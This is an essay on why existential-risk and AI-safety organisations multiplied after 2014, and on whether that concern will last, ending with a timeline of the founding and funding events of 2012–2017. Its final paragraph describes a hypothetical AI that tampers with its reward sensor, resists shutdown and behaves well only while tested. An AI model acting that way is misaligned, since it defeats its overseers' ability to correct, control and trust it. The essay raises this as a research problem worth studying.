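# The growth of existential-risk research organisations since 2014, and whether the concern will last

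## Existential-risk research before 2014

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and of ways to prevent them. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. In 2013 only a handful of institutes did this work under that name. Their number has since multiplied, most of all in AI safety. AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, and here the term mainly refers to the part that grew out of worry about catastrophe.

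### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The usual definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens one person, a local group or all of humankind. Intensity is whether the harm is endurable, meaning that people can recover from it or learn to live with it, or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually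 recover from either. A risk can be existential without killing anyone. Bostrom's "crunches" are futures in which people live on but can never develop into anything beyond present-day humans.

Bostrom's third scale is probability, which he meant subjectively. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, given what was known at the time, there was some chance of disaster. By this standard, a fear may still have been reasonable even if the disaster never happened, which makes it harder to judge old warnings by their outcomes.

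Six years later, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) defined the wider term, global catastrophic risk, in the essay collection *Global catastrophic risks*, as anything that could do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". On an accompanying web page, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Future of Humanity Institute included disasters causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, excluded those causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and saw no need yet to draw a line in between. An influenza pandemic could easily qualify while falling far short of Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018), treat existential risks as an especially severe kind of global catastrophic risk, distinguished by whether recovery remains possible.

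*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls Bostrom's threshold for existential risk unnecessarily high because it excludes mass suffering on a planetary scale if the species survives. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining existential risk by the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, which would cover cases such as a global tyranny that eventually collapses. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, weighs both kinds of definition, by lost potential and by lost expected value. The choice of definition affects any count of organisations, since a group that prepares for pandemics belongs to the field under a wider definition but perhaps not under a narrower one.

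### Why the subject came late

Human extinction is a recent idea in science, although stories about the end of the world are among the oldest there are. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by Beard and Torres (2024), gives four reasons. Naturalists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Before Darwin, scholars tended to set humans apart from nature, so the loss of the mastodon did not obviously suggest that people could die out too. Almost all accounts of humanity's end were religious. And until the second half of the twentieth century, the eventual running-down of the universe was the only mechanism scientists agreed could kill everyone. The historian Thomas Moynihan, whose argument is summarised on the Hear This Idea podcast page *Thomas Moynihan on the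 History of Existential Risk*, adds that a religious apocalypse delivers a judgement and usually leaves conscious life going on elsewhere, whereas extinction has no meaning and the universe carries on without us. He also stresses probability theory, because until Thomas Bayes's work in the eighteenth century nobody could reason numerically about the chance of something that had never happened. Nuclear weapons provided a credible mechanism for extinction, and the atomic scientists who organised against them after 1945 were the field's closest predecessors.

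### The first organisations

Beard and Torres date existential risk studies, the academic field that treats all such dangers as one subject, to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom complained there that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks, though he gave no count. A few pages later he called the literature on preventing nuclear war vast and said he had nothing to add to it. So scholars had neglected existential risk as a category, along with some of the more speculative risks. He also thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure was his "subjective opinion", not based on a model, though he added that even 1% would justify serious attention.

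Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI, but Yudkowsky came to fear that future systems might become superintelligent (far more capable than any human) and dangerous. In 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley and turned to managing that danger, which is perhaps why Beard and Torres give 2005 as its founding date. From 2006 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with early funding from the investor Peter Thiel. The institute was still small in 2011, when its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It sold its name and the Summit in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the next month.

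The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was based, opened at Oxford in 2005 by most accounts and has since closed. (Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's wording suggests 2003, the year the cosmologist Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*.) It belonged to the philosophy faculty and to a university school for research on the twenty-first century. In 2008 it listed global catastrophic risk as one of four linked research programmes. That July it held a four-day conference on the subject, and in the same month Bostrom and Ćirković brought out a volume that drew on 25 experts. The field was so small that a single book could hold a fair sample of the people willing to write about these risks side by side, and most of them had made their names in other disciplines.

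The risk scholar Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. In 2012 Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge to study extinction-level threats from technology. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh also list the Global Challenges Foundation (2012) and Kyoto University's Global Survivability Institute (2013).

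Two of these organisations were founded in the eleven years from 2000 to 2010, and four in the next three years. The list is short and surely incomplete, so the ratio is weak evidence, but it suggests that the pace had begun to pick up before 2014. An explanation that starts with an event of that year would have to account for this.

### Effective altruism and the case for extinction risk

A new constituency, effective altruism, appeared between the founding of the first two institutes and the later ones. The movement began around 2009, and its members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had decided to give away a significant share of his income, partly under the influence of Peter Singer, who had argued that we owe as much to a stranger 10,000 miles away as to someone drowning in front of us. Enough people asked Ord about his decision that he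 co-founded Giving What We Can, a society for such donors. In line with Singer's argument, the early effective altruists raised money to fight malaria and other tropical diseases.

A method for comparing causes led to the concern with extinction. Beard and Torres credit the method to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. It compares problems by how important, neglected and tractable they are, with tractability meaning how far extra effort would help. The next step was to argue that if distance in space makes no moral difference, distance in time should make none either, and that most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Nick Beckstead argued for it at length in his doctoral thesis.

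The argument for the importance of reducing existential risk is mostly a calculation of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity survives another 10 million years, some 500 trillion people could yet live. By that estimate, an action that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 500 million lives in expectation, far more than any malaria charity could. Estimates that assume people settle other star systems are much larger. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, concluded that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in risk are enormously valuable.

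It was easy to show that existential risk was neglected, and Bostrom had already given an economic explanation: markets supply too little safety from extinction because it is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it.

Tractability was the hardest of the three to establish. Some dangers had obvious things to fund, such as telescopes to track asteroids. Making superintelligent machines safe meant solving a research problem, how to give them goals that match human values, and so few people had worked on it that there was little past work to judge by. Many effective altruists nonetheless came to favour AI safety, though, as Beard and Torres explain, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. Climate change and nuclear security already had money and staff, so an extra dollar would do more in AI safety, which had almost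 none. Each new AI safety organisation weakens this argument by making the field a little less neglected.

Many philosophers reject longtermism's step from existing people to possible ones. In Jan Narveson's much-quoted line, we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Others think a method must be flawed if it lets a one-in-a-million change outweigh every present need. Whether the case for reducing existential risk holds without longtermism seems to depend on how large the risk is. Ord later put the chance of existential catastrophe within the next century at about one in six, and anyone who believes a number like that has ample reason to act for the sake of people alive today. If the true figure is a tiny fraction of a per cent, the case depends almost entirely on people not yet born.

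### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three "waves", by which they mean sets of concepts, values and methods.

The first was transhumanist. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and Bostrom's early work combined this with a utilitarian wish for as much well-being as possible. His definition stresses lost potential because, for someone who hopes for a vast posthuman civilisation, permanent stagnation is nearly as great a disaster as extinction. Transhumanism also explains why the founders of the early institutes were often enthusiastic about the technologies they warned about. They thought humanity needed advanced AI to reach that future and could be destroyed by it on the way. They studied hazards one at a time, tracing the path from cause to catastrophe and looking for a point where it could be interrupted.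 Beard and Torres think the philosophy lost the field allies, since few outsiders shared the goal.

Effective altruists made up the second wave. They dropped transhumanism as a starting point but kept the interest in maximising value, and they introduced expected-value reasoning, surveys of expert opinion and explicit numerical guesses. Beard and Torres credit the movement with supporting the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI and helping to found the Cambridge centre, and they regard this influx of resources as perhaps its most significant contribution to the field. They also worry that researchers may have withheld criticism for fear of losing funding.

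The third wave focuses on systems, and its researchers doubt that catastrophe must come from a single spectacular event. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas argue that existential outcomes may arise from several interacting social and natural processes, none of them alarming on its own. On this view, a society's vulnerability matters as much as the size of the shock. Karin Kuhlemann similarly contrasts "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological and fit neatly into a discipline, with "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and the loss of fresh water, which build slowly out of ordinary behaviour. She also bases her case on harm to living people rather than on the loss of a grand future.

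Beard and Torres caution that the waves are not cohesive social groups, that many scholars have moved between them without greatly changing their views, and that no wave has replaced the one before. The history of the organisations supports this. Effective altruists helped start the Cambridge centre, and six years later a team there published one of the main systems-based classifications of risk. Baum founded his institute during the second wave and co-wrote an early paper of the third. It also matters that Beard and Torres are researchers in the field and count Torres's own papers in the third wave.

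At the end of 2013, the field had a definition, a moral argument and perhaps half a dozen organisations. The argument did not depend on any new discovery, and Bostrom had set out much of it more than ten years earlier, so why did the growth come when it did? Will the growth last, or does it depend on a few donors and a period of public excitement about AI? What happened to earlier generations who organised against a catastrophe they thought was near?

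## Five explanations of growth, and what each predicts

Organisations multiplied after 2013, so something other than the moral argument must have changed. Perhaps people saw evidence that the danger was growing, or a few donors began to pay for the work. Perhaps an intellectual movement recruited well, or AI companies gained from talk of how powerful their products were. Attention may also have risen as it does with any fashion. All five explanations could be true, but they give different reasons to expect the growth to continue or stop.

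### Evidence of a growing danger

The simplest explanation is that AI systems became more capable and people reacted. People who had based their arguments on hypothetical systems could now cite real ones. This explanation can be right even if the danger was not real, as long as a reasonable person following the subject at the time would have become more worried.

This explanation also accounts for which fields grew. AI progressed rapidly while asteroids became no more dangerous, so people who respond to evidence should have founded many more AI safety groups than asteroid groups. The explanation also predicts that if researchers found advanced AI easy to control, concern should fall and organisations should shrink, even if they still had money. If concern grew after every alarming result but never fell after reassuring ones, it would need another explanation.

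Roughly speaking, sociologists once thought that most social movements began when people came to share a grievance and a belief about its cause, and that organisations followed. *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) cited several studies that had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they protested. It also described how older Americans came to lobby for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for the elderly. They needed money for medical care, but they joined lobbying groups only after the legislation was before Congress, and the organisers came from a body that the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, had set up. Similarly, many people could worry about AI for years without anybody founding an organisation.

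### Money from a few donors

McCarthy and Zald's alternative, resource mobilisation, holds that movements grow more because money and organisers become available than because grievances grow. They were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to support a movement if it is well organised and has the resources of an established elite. If there is always enough discontent, it cannot explain why a movement grows in one decade and not in another, but a change in funding can.

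McCarthy and Zald treated organisations that share a goal as forming an industry, in which they compete for donations much as firms compete for customers. Some of the donors are "conscience constituents", who support a cause without standing to benefit directly from its success. McCarthy and Zald expected more organisations to appear when these sympathisers had more to spare, however poor the beneficiaries were, because rich sympathisers give ambitious organisers a reason to start them.

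Existential risk is close to the extreme case of this. If longtermists are right, most of the beneficiaries have not been born, so all the money must come from people alive now. Those people may also be protecting themselves and their children, so they are not pure conscience constituents. The field was also so small in 2013 that one or two large donors could have transformed it.

Several further hypotheses describe how money changes a movement. As competition for donations increases, new organisations choose narrower goals to distinguish themselves from the old ones. Larger incomes pay for more professional staff, and a large enough industry lets people spend whole careers on the cause, moving between employers. Established organisations survive a downturn better than new ones because they have donors, experience and a reputation. But McCarthy and Zald also called conscience constituents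 "fickle", since people with wide-ranging concerns can easily move on to another. They thought income was least stable when it came from donors who had no personal contact with the organisation and treated a gift like any other marginal expense. They were thinking of mass mailings. A foundation with its own research staff is probably steadier from year to year, but losing it would do far more damage.

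McCarthy and Zald offered this as a partial theory and drew mainly on American organisations of the left. The reading list for a University of Wisconsin–Madison sociology course, *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, describes some of their hypotheses as "clearly wrong" and others as "quite useful". The theory does not explain why donors choose one cause over another. If the evidence about AI convinced donors to give, then it had its effect through their money. The funding and evidence explanations can be told apart only by timing, for example if many organisations were founded after a large gift in a period when nobody had learned much about the danger.

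### A movement that recruited well

Money also needs people to spend it on. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, applied the study of social movements to scholarship. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme in the face of resistance from other scholars. Researchers whose ideas are uncontroversial don't need a movement. Frickel and Gross put forward four propositions about when such movements arise and succeed:

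1. A movement is likelier to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main intellectual tendencies of the day. Established scholars can afford the risk to their careers. Rees could warn about catastrophe more safely than a doctoral student could.
2. It is likelier to succeed when its members can get the resources they need. Frickel and Gross treat money and opportunities to publish as fundamental, and also discuss jobs, prestige and organisation.
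3. It does better with more places where members have sustained contact with potential recruits, such as laboratories and departments with graduate students.
4. It succeeds only if members present their ideas in a way that fits the existing concerns of the people they want to win over.

Effective altruism seems to have helped with the last two. Its members were meeting to discuss what to do with their incomes and careers, and a recruiter could argue for work on preventing extinction in terms they already accepted. AI safety could also appeal to computer scientists as an unsolved technical problem, whatever they thought of longtermism.

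In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), an interview by Muehlhauser for MIRI, Frickel rejected the common belief that the best new ideas drive science. He thought ideas won when their champions had built networks and alliances. Climate scientists, for example, had good data but still had to organise against people who denied climate change. This theory explains how ideas win but leaves open whether they are true, so good recruitment is no evidence that the recruiters were wrong.

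MIRI interviewed Frickel, a sociologist of intellectual movements, in July 2014, just before the field grew. He said the theory could be seen as something like a recipe for building a movement, though one still under development. Muehlhauser (2017), in *New Report on Early Field Growth*, then studied how to build a field for the Open Philanthropy Project, using cases that ranged from bioethics and American geriatrics to cryonics and the conservative legal movement. He concluded that people had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, and that these often worked. Deliberate spending on recruitment, training and new organisations to enlarge a field is called field-building.

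Donors can pay for recruitment, so their influence is hard to separate from that of the recruiters. It would help to study places that had one without the other, such as a well-attended student group with no budget or a generous grant programme that few people applied to. Frickel and Gross's theory is about scholars, so it fits university groups better than the many new organisations that are charities outside universities. They think a movement can succeed only if its members eventually get secure academic posts. They also regard all such movements as temporary, so a field that lasts presumably does so by becoming an ordinary academic field.

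### The interests of AI companies

When a company warns that its technology might one day overpower humanity, it also tells investors and customers that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. The warning may also draw regulators' attention away from the harm existing products do, and support a case for safety rules that large companies could afford to follow but small rivals could not. If so, AI companies have reason to pay safety researchers and repeat their warnings, whether or not their managers believe them.

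Resource mobilisation theory allows for this. McCarthy and Zald noted that people who provide money, facilities and even labour may have no commitment to a movement's values. They went further, suggesting that "issue entrepreneurs" and organisations may create the discontent they then claim to represent.

If companies' self-interest drove the growth, warnings should cluster around product launches, fund-raising and debates over legislation. Companies should favour rules that burden their competitors and resist those that burden themselves. They should fund groups that study the safety of advanced AI, and give very little to groups that want to stop its development. It would count against this explanation if companies repeatedly gave up substantial revenue because of their own warnings, although a cynic could call one such sacrifice advertising.

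The explanation that existential-risk research grew because it helps companies promote their AI products cannot account for the field's origins. The Singularity Institute existed long before any company had such products, and groups that worry about pandemics or nuclear war have nothing to do with selling AI. The explanation may still help to show why AI-risk research grew so much faster than the rest of the field. Evidence that the companies benefited would not be enough to establish this, because they could have benefited without contributing to the growth.

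### Attention that rises and falls

The economist Anthony Downs offered the best-known account of public concern as a kind of fashion. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans' perception of most domestic "crises" reflects changes in real conditions less than it reflects a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom. Downs divided this issue-attention cycle into five stages:

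1. In the pre-problem stage, some experts or interest groups are alarmed and the public is not. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public becomes interested.
2. Then comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic series of events, or something else, makes people suddenly aware of the problem, and they are confident that society can solve it fairly quickly.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost. It would take a great deal of money and also sacrifices by large groups, because millions may benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Cars produce smog, for example, but people like driving.
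4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, others feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others are bored. By now a newer issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue receives less attention, with occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes that people set up at the height of their interest almost always persist, and the problem gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

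Downs thought that only some problems followed this course, and that they tended to have three features: a minority suffered from them much more than most people did, they arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and they were not intrinsically exciting, or no longer were. Existential risk fits this description only partly. Human extinction hasn't happened, so people have no daily experience of it to hold their attention, which probably has the same effect as the first feature. The second feature fits AI, which is profitable for its makers and useful to many other people, but not asteroids. The third fits neither, because the end of the world is an exciting subject. Boredom may therefore not set in as Downs described.

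Downs based the cycle on his own perception of the environmental issue, without measuring attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting each time the US federal government created, replaced or abolished a body between 1933 and 1982, a total of 2,071 events. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. In the five areas where the paper could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% greater afterwards, so governments rarely went back to ignoring a subject.

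The 66% figure needs some caution. Education is one of the five areas, yet Peters and Hogwood found that its busiest decade was the 1970s, the last in their data. Their measure of activity also counts the abolition of organisations, though they found that the creation of new ones tended to be higher after the peak too. A bigger limitation here is that they studied federal bodies, which have their own laws and budgets. A charity that depends on annual grants has much less protection when people lose interest.

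Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether, in his third stage, people discover the cost before or after the government has acted. If they discover it afterwards, an agency already exists, with employees and clients who will defend it. A short period of alarm about AI could therefore have lasting effects if legislators acted during it, and very few if they waited.

### Why new foundings slow down

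The number of AI safety organisations founded each year could fall sharply because many already exist, even if interest in the field has not faded. Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, studied the founding of national labour unions in the United States from 1836 to 1985. The founding rate at first rose with the number of existing unions, then fell as that number grew further. This pattern is called density dependence, where density means the number of organisations of a given kind.

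*Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (Carroll, 1996) attributes the pattern to two forces, legitimation and competition. Legitimation means that a new kind of organisation comes to seem normal. The first few founders have to explain themselves to funders, recruits and suppliers, and each additional organisation makes this easier for the next, though by a smaller amount each time. Competition has the opposite effect, because even organisations on friendly terms need the same limited supply of money and people.

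In the model that Hannan and Carroll developed, the founding rate is proportional to

exp(αN − βN²),

where N is the number of existing organisations, α is the strength of legitimation and β the strength of competition. At first the squared term is tiny and legitimation dominates. As N increases, the squared term grows faster and eventually catches up. The rate is highest where the slope of the exponent, α − 2βN, equals zero, which is at N = α/(2β). At twice that number the two terms cancel and the rate is back where it started.

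In a hypothetical example with α = 0.02 and β = 0.00005, foundings peak at 0.02/0.0001 = 200 organisations. The exponent there is 4 − 2 = 2, so the rate is exp(2), or about 7.4 times the starting rate. It falls to about 4.5 times the starting rate at 300 organisations and returns to the starting rate at 400. This decline happens without anyone becoming less worried. The total number of organisations may keep rising well after foundings peak, since it falls only when closures outnumber foundings.

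The number of organisations is a poor guide to the size of a movement. The number of American unions stopped growing about 40 years before their membership began to surge. Hannan and Freeman mention one union, of skilled printers of banknotes and stock certificates, that never had more than 300 members and was still active in 1985, after 86 years. They also found that the growth of industrial unions held back the founding of craft unions, but that the growth of craft unions had no effect on the founding of industrial ones. AI safety groups might similarly discourage the founding of groups concerned with other risks if both attract the same donors.

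Success can also slow the founding of new organisations. Archibald (2008) studied self-help and mutual-aid organisations between 1955 and 2000 and found that social and political acceptance helped new ones to form at first but later made it harder. A list of existential-risk organisations that leaves out those that closed or never got going would make the field seem much more durable than it is. In the car industry, for example, Carroll reports that he and Hannan found 2,149 American manufacturers between 1885 and 1981, along with more than 3,000 organised attempts that never produced a car. Most of the forgotten firms were small.

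### What would count as lasting

"Lasting" and "passing" need definitions strict enough that a prediction of either could turn out to be wrong. One test is survival after a shock, such as the loss of a main donor, a university host or political support. Peters and Hogwood distinguish between maintenance (an organisation continues with the same task), succession (another replaces it) and termination (nothing replaces it). Succession should count as survival here, because the question is whether the work continues. A reasonable threshold is that more than half of the affected staff are still working on the problem somewhere three years after the shock. These figures are arbitrary, but it helps to choose them before looking at the results.

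Breadth of funding can show how the field would cope with a future shock. A broadly funded field could lose its largest donor and still cover more than half of its costs. Donors should count as separate only if the same event is unlikely to ruin them both, so ten people whose fortunes all depend on AI shares offer less protection than ten whose fortunes are unrelated.

A further test is whether the concern has become institutionalised, meaning that it has passed into laws, budgets, standing bodies and professions that outlive public attention. A statute with money to enforce it or a permanent professorship counts, but a voluntary promise or a two-year fellowship does not, although either of the latter may lead to something that does.

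Finally, there is salience, which is how highly people rank an issue against others, rather than whether they agree that it is a problem. Someone may tell a pollster that AI could wipe out humanity and still vote based on food prices. The concern has lasted in this sense if salience is still clearly above its level before the rise some years after the peak. Nobody can test this until attention has fallen.

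A concern counts as lasting if it passes all four tests and as temporary if it fails them all. Mixed results are possible, and Downs would expect attention to fall while agencies remain. Survival would not prove that a concern was justified. McCarthy and Zald assume that organisations, once formed, act as though survival were their main goal, so some could outlive the danger they were set up to prevent.

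The five explanations may describe different links in the same chain. New evidence might persuade a rich donor, who pays for a training programme, whose graduates go to work for an AI company, whose executives repeat their warnings to journalists, who start a wave of public alarm. The useful question is how much of the growth would have happened without each link. If one of them did most of the work, the pattern should look something like this:

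| Explanation | Timing | Money | Opinion | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of growing danger | Foundings follow new evidence and slow down if the evidence becomes reassuring | Many independent donors start giving after the evidence appears | Well-informed people change their minds first, including some with no stake in the field | Organisations find new donors after a loss for as long as the danger seems real |
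| A few donors | Foundings follow large gifts, even when little is new about the danger | A few sources pay for most of the work | Public opinion need not change at all | Many organisations close or shrink when a main donor leaves, and older ones do best |
| A movement that recruited well | Growth follows new courses, fellowships and student groups | Much of the spending goes on training, and some groups grow with little money | Concern is strongest among people near the recruiting sites | The field lasts if its members obtain permanent posts |
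| Company interests | Warnings cluster around product launches, fund-raising and legislation | Companies provide money and jobs, but rarely to groups that want to stop them | People come to think of AI as powerful as well as dangerous | Support disappears when the warnings start to cost companies money |
| Fashion | Attention jumps, often after dramatic events, and declines with the problem unsolved | Donations rise and fall with news coverage | Salience peaks and falls, but stays above its original level | Public agencies mostly remain, while groups that depend on public enthusiasm shrink |

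## The sequence of events from 2012 to 2017

Technical results should come before the new organisations if evidence drove the growth, and large gifts should come before them if donors did. Most of the events that could distinguish these two explanations took place between 2012 and 2017.

### Before 2014

In autumn 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. The team used deep learning, in which large networks of simple computing units learn patterns from data. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the improvement on the previous year at 9.4 percentage points, when about 3 was typical. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Karnofsky ran the Open Philanthropy Project (since renamed Coefficient Giving), so his posts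 are also evidence of what persuaded a major donor.

Companies were quick to invest. Facebook announced an AI laboratory in 2013, and Google bought the London company DeepMind in January 2014, for $500 million according to Karnofsky. He quoted a prominent researcher's estimate that industry had probably spent more on AI in five years than governments had since the 1950s.

People worried about AI had already begun to organise. Journalists were writing about the planned Cambridge centre in November 2012, within weeks of the Toronto result, which surely came too late to have inspired it. In October 2013, when Bostrom was already preparing his next book, Karnofsky questioned MIRI about its plans. In the transcript *conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2013), a MIRI representative explains that the institute could concentrate on technical research because other groups had taken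 over the strategic research, community-building and training that had occupied it for most of its history. McCarthy and Zald expected this kind of specialisation in a growing industry.

Karnofsky's interest also predates the events of 2014. In January of that year, he told MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky that he was interested in global catastrophic risks, and that debating whether to prefer that term to "existential risk" would be rather silly (*01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*, 2014).

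### An institute, an article and a book

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014: the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Jaan Tallinn, who had already co-founded the Cambridge centre. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) dates the founding to May, probably because the institute held its opening event then. The institute's stated focus was the danger from human-level AI. It needed little money at first because volunteers did all the work for more than a year.

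In April Tegmark published an article in the *Huffington Post* with two other physicists, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The article and the institute appeared within weeks of each other and involved some of the same people, including Wilczek, who spoke at the institute's opening event.

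Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in July and became a *New York Times* bestseller. As Pueyo complains, writers on the subject treated a hostile superintelligence mainly as a technical failure, in which programmers specify the wrong goals, and left out the economic and political system. That framing probably helped the field, because computer scientists could work on badly specified goals without taking a position on capitalism.

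In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat".

### January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015 and released an open letter that many leading AI researchers signed. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the signatories argued that AI had become successful enough to make research on keeping it "robust and beneficial" important and timely. The letter was mild, but an accompanying document on research priorities went further, noting that few researchers would confidently call the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks negligible.

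On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprints his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and he agreed with them. But he had called AI the biggest threat three months earlier, so his concern must have predated the letter. The letter may have convinced him that there was respectable research to fund. He had also attended the conference and was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre, as the centre noted when it welcomed the gift (CSER, 2015). Bill Gates gave his own warning about superintelligence on 28 January.

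### What the first grants paid for

Published figures for the grants range from $6.5 million to $11 million, mostly because they measure different things. The institute planned to award about $6 million of Musk's money in a first round, and his terms allowed $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, for a possible total of just under $7.2 million. This agrees with the institute's press release of 1 July, Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, which gives "about $7 million" for 37 teams. The headline of the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* evidently adds Open Philanthropy's money to Musk's whole $10 million gift. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* wrongly suggests that all $10 million would go to the 37 projects. A later record, the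 Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million, and the reason for the smaller total is unclear.

The grants totalled $7 million and averaged roughly $190,000. The largest, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre. One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2015) calculated in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this sum and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

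Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. It was very pleased with the overall quality of the applications, though it found fewer very strong proposals in the first round than it had expected from the institute's estimate. The organisers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some leading institutions then withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets partly explained why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technology that had made the subject urgent.

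How much of this research would have happened without the money? Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) attempts an answer, with low confidence, since its staff had not evaluated the projects in depth:

- Four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others seemed promising and unlikely to have gone ahead without the competition.
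- Eight went to effective altruists who would probably have done something similar anyway.
- Six concerned policy and strategy, and at least some of those would probably have happened too.

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers were applying the AI safety label to work they would have done anyway. If many did, the field grew less than a list of grants suggests. But the competition and the open letter may have had effects beyond the 37 projects. An official at the National Science Foundation, the American government's research funder, contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals.

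### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

Karnofsky had first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007 and hadn't been convinced. He wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned, and guessed that the rest had good reasons they weren't bothering to explain. In a September 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had changed his mind after getting to know AI researchers, seeing how they and others received *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports from Puerto Rico. He had come to think that nobody had the relevant expertise, because the problem belonged to no existing field.

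Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and a major one in May 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the post explaining the second decision, Karnofsky judged the cause by its importance, neglect and tractability. Its importance depended on his forecast of at least a 10% chance, within 20 years, of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He based this forecast largely on long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were close friends he had met through effective altruism and GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began. Expert surveys also supported the forecast, but Karnofsky gave them less weight because he thought the respondents had answered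 off the cuff.

He thought the cause neglected partly because Musk, the only comparably large private funder he knew of, had turned his attention to OpenAI.

Karnofsky's biggest reservation had been about tractability, but conversations about specific technical problems reduced it. One such problem concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A program that plays video games can increase its reward only by scoring points, but a more capable system with access to the outside world might tamper with the sensor that reports its reward and resist being switched off. It could behave well in every test and do these things only after its release. Karnofsky thought researchers could usefully start on such problems immediately, even if transformative AI was a century away.

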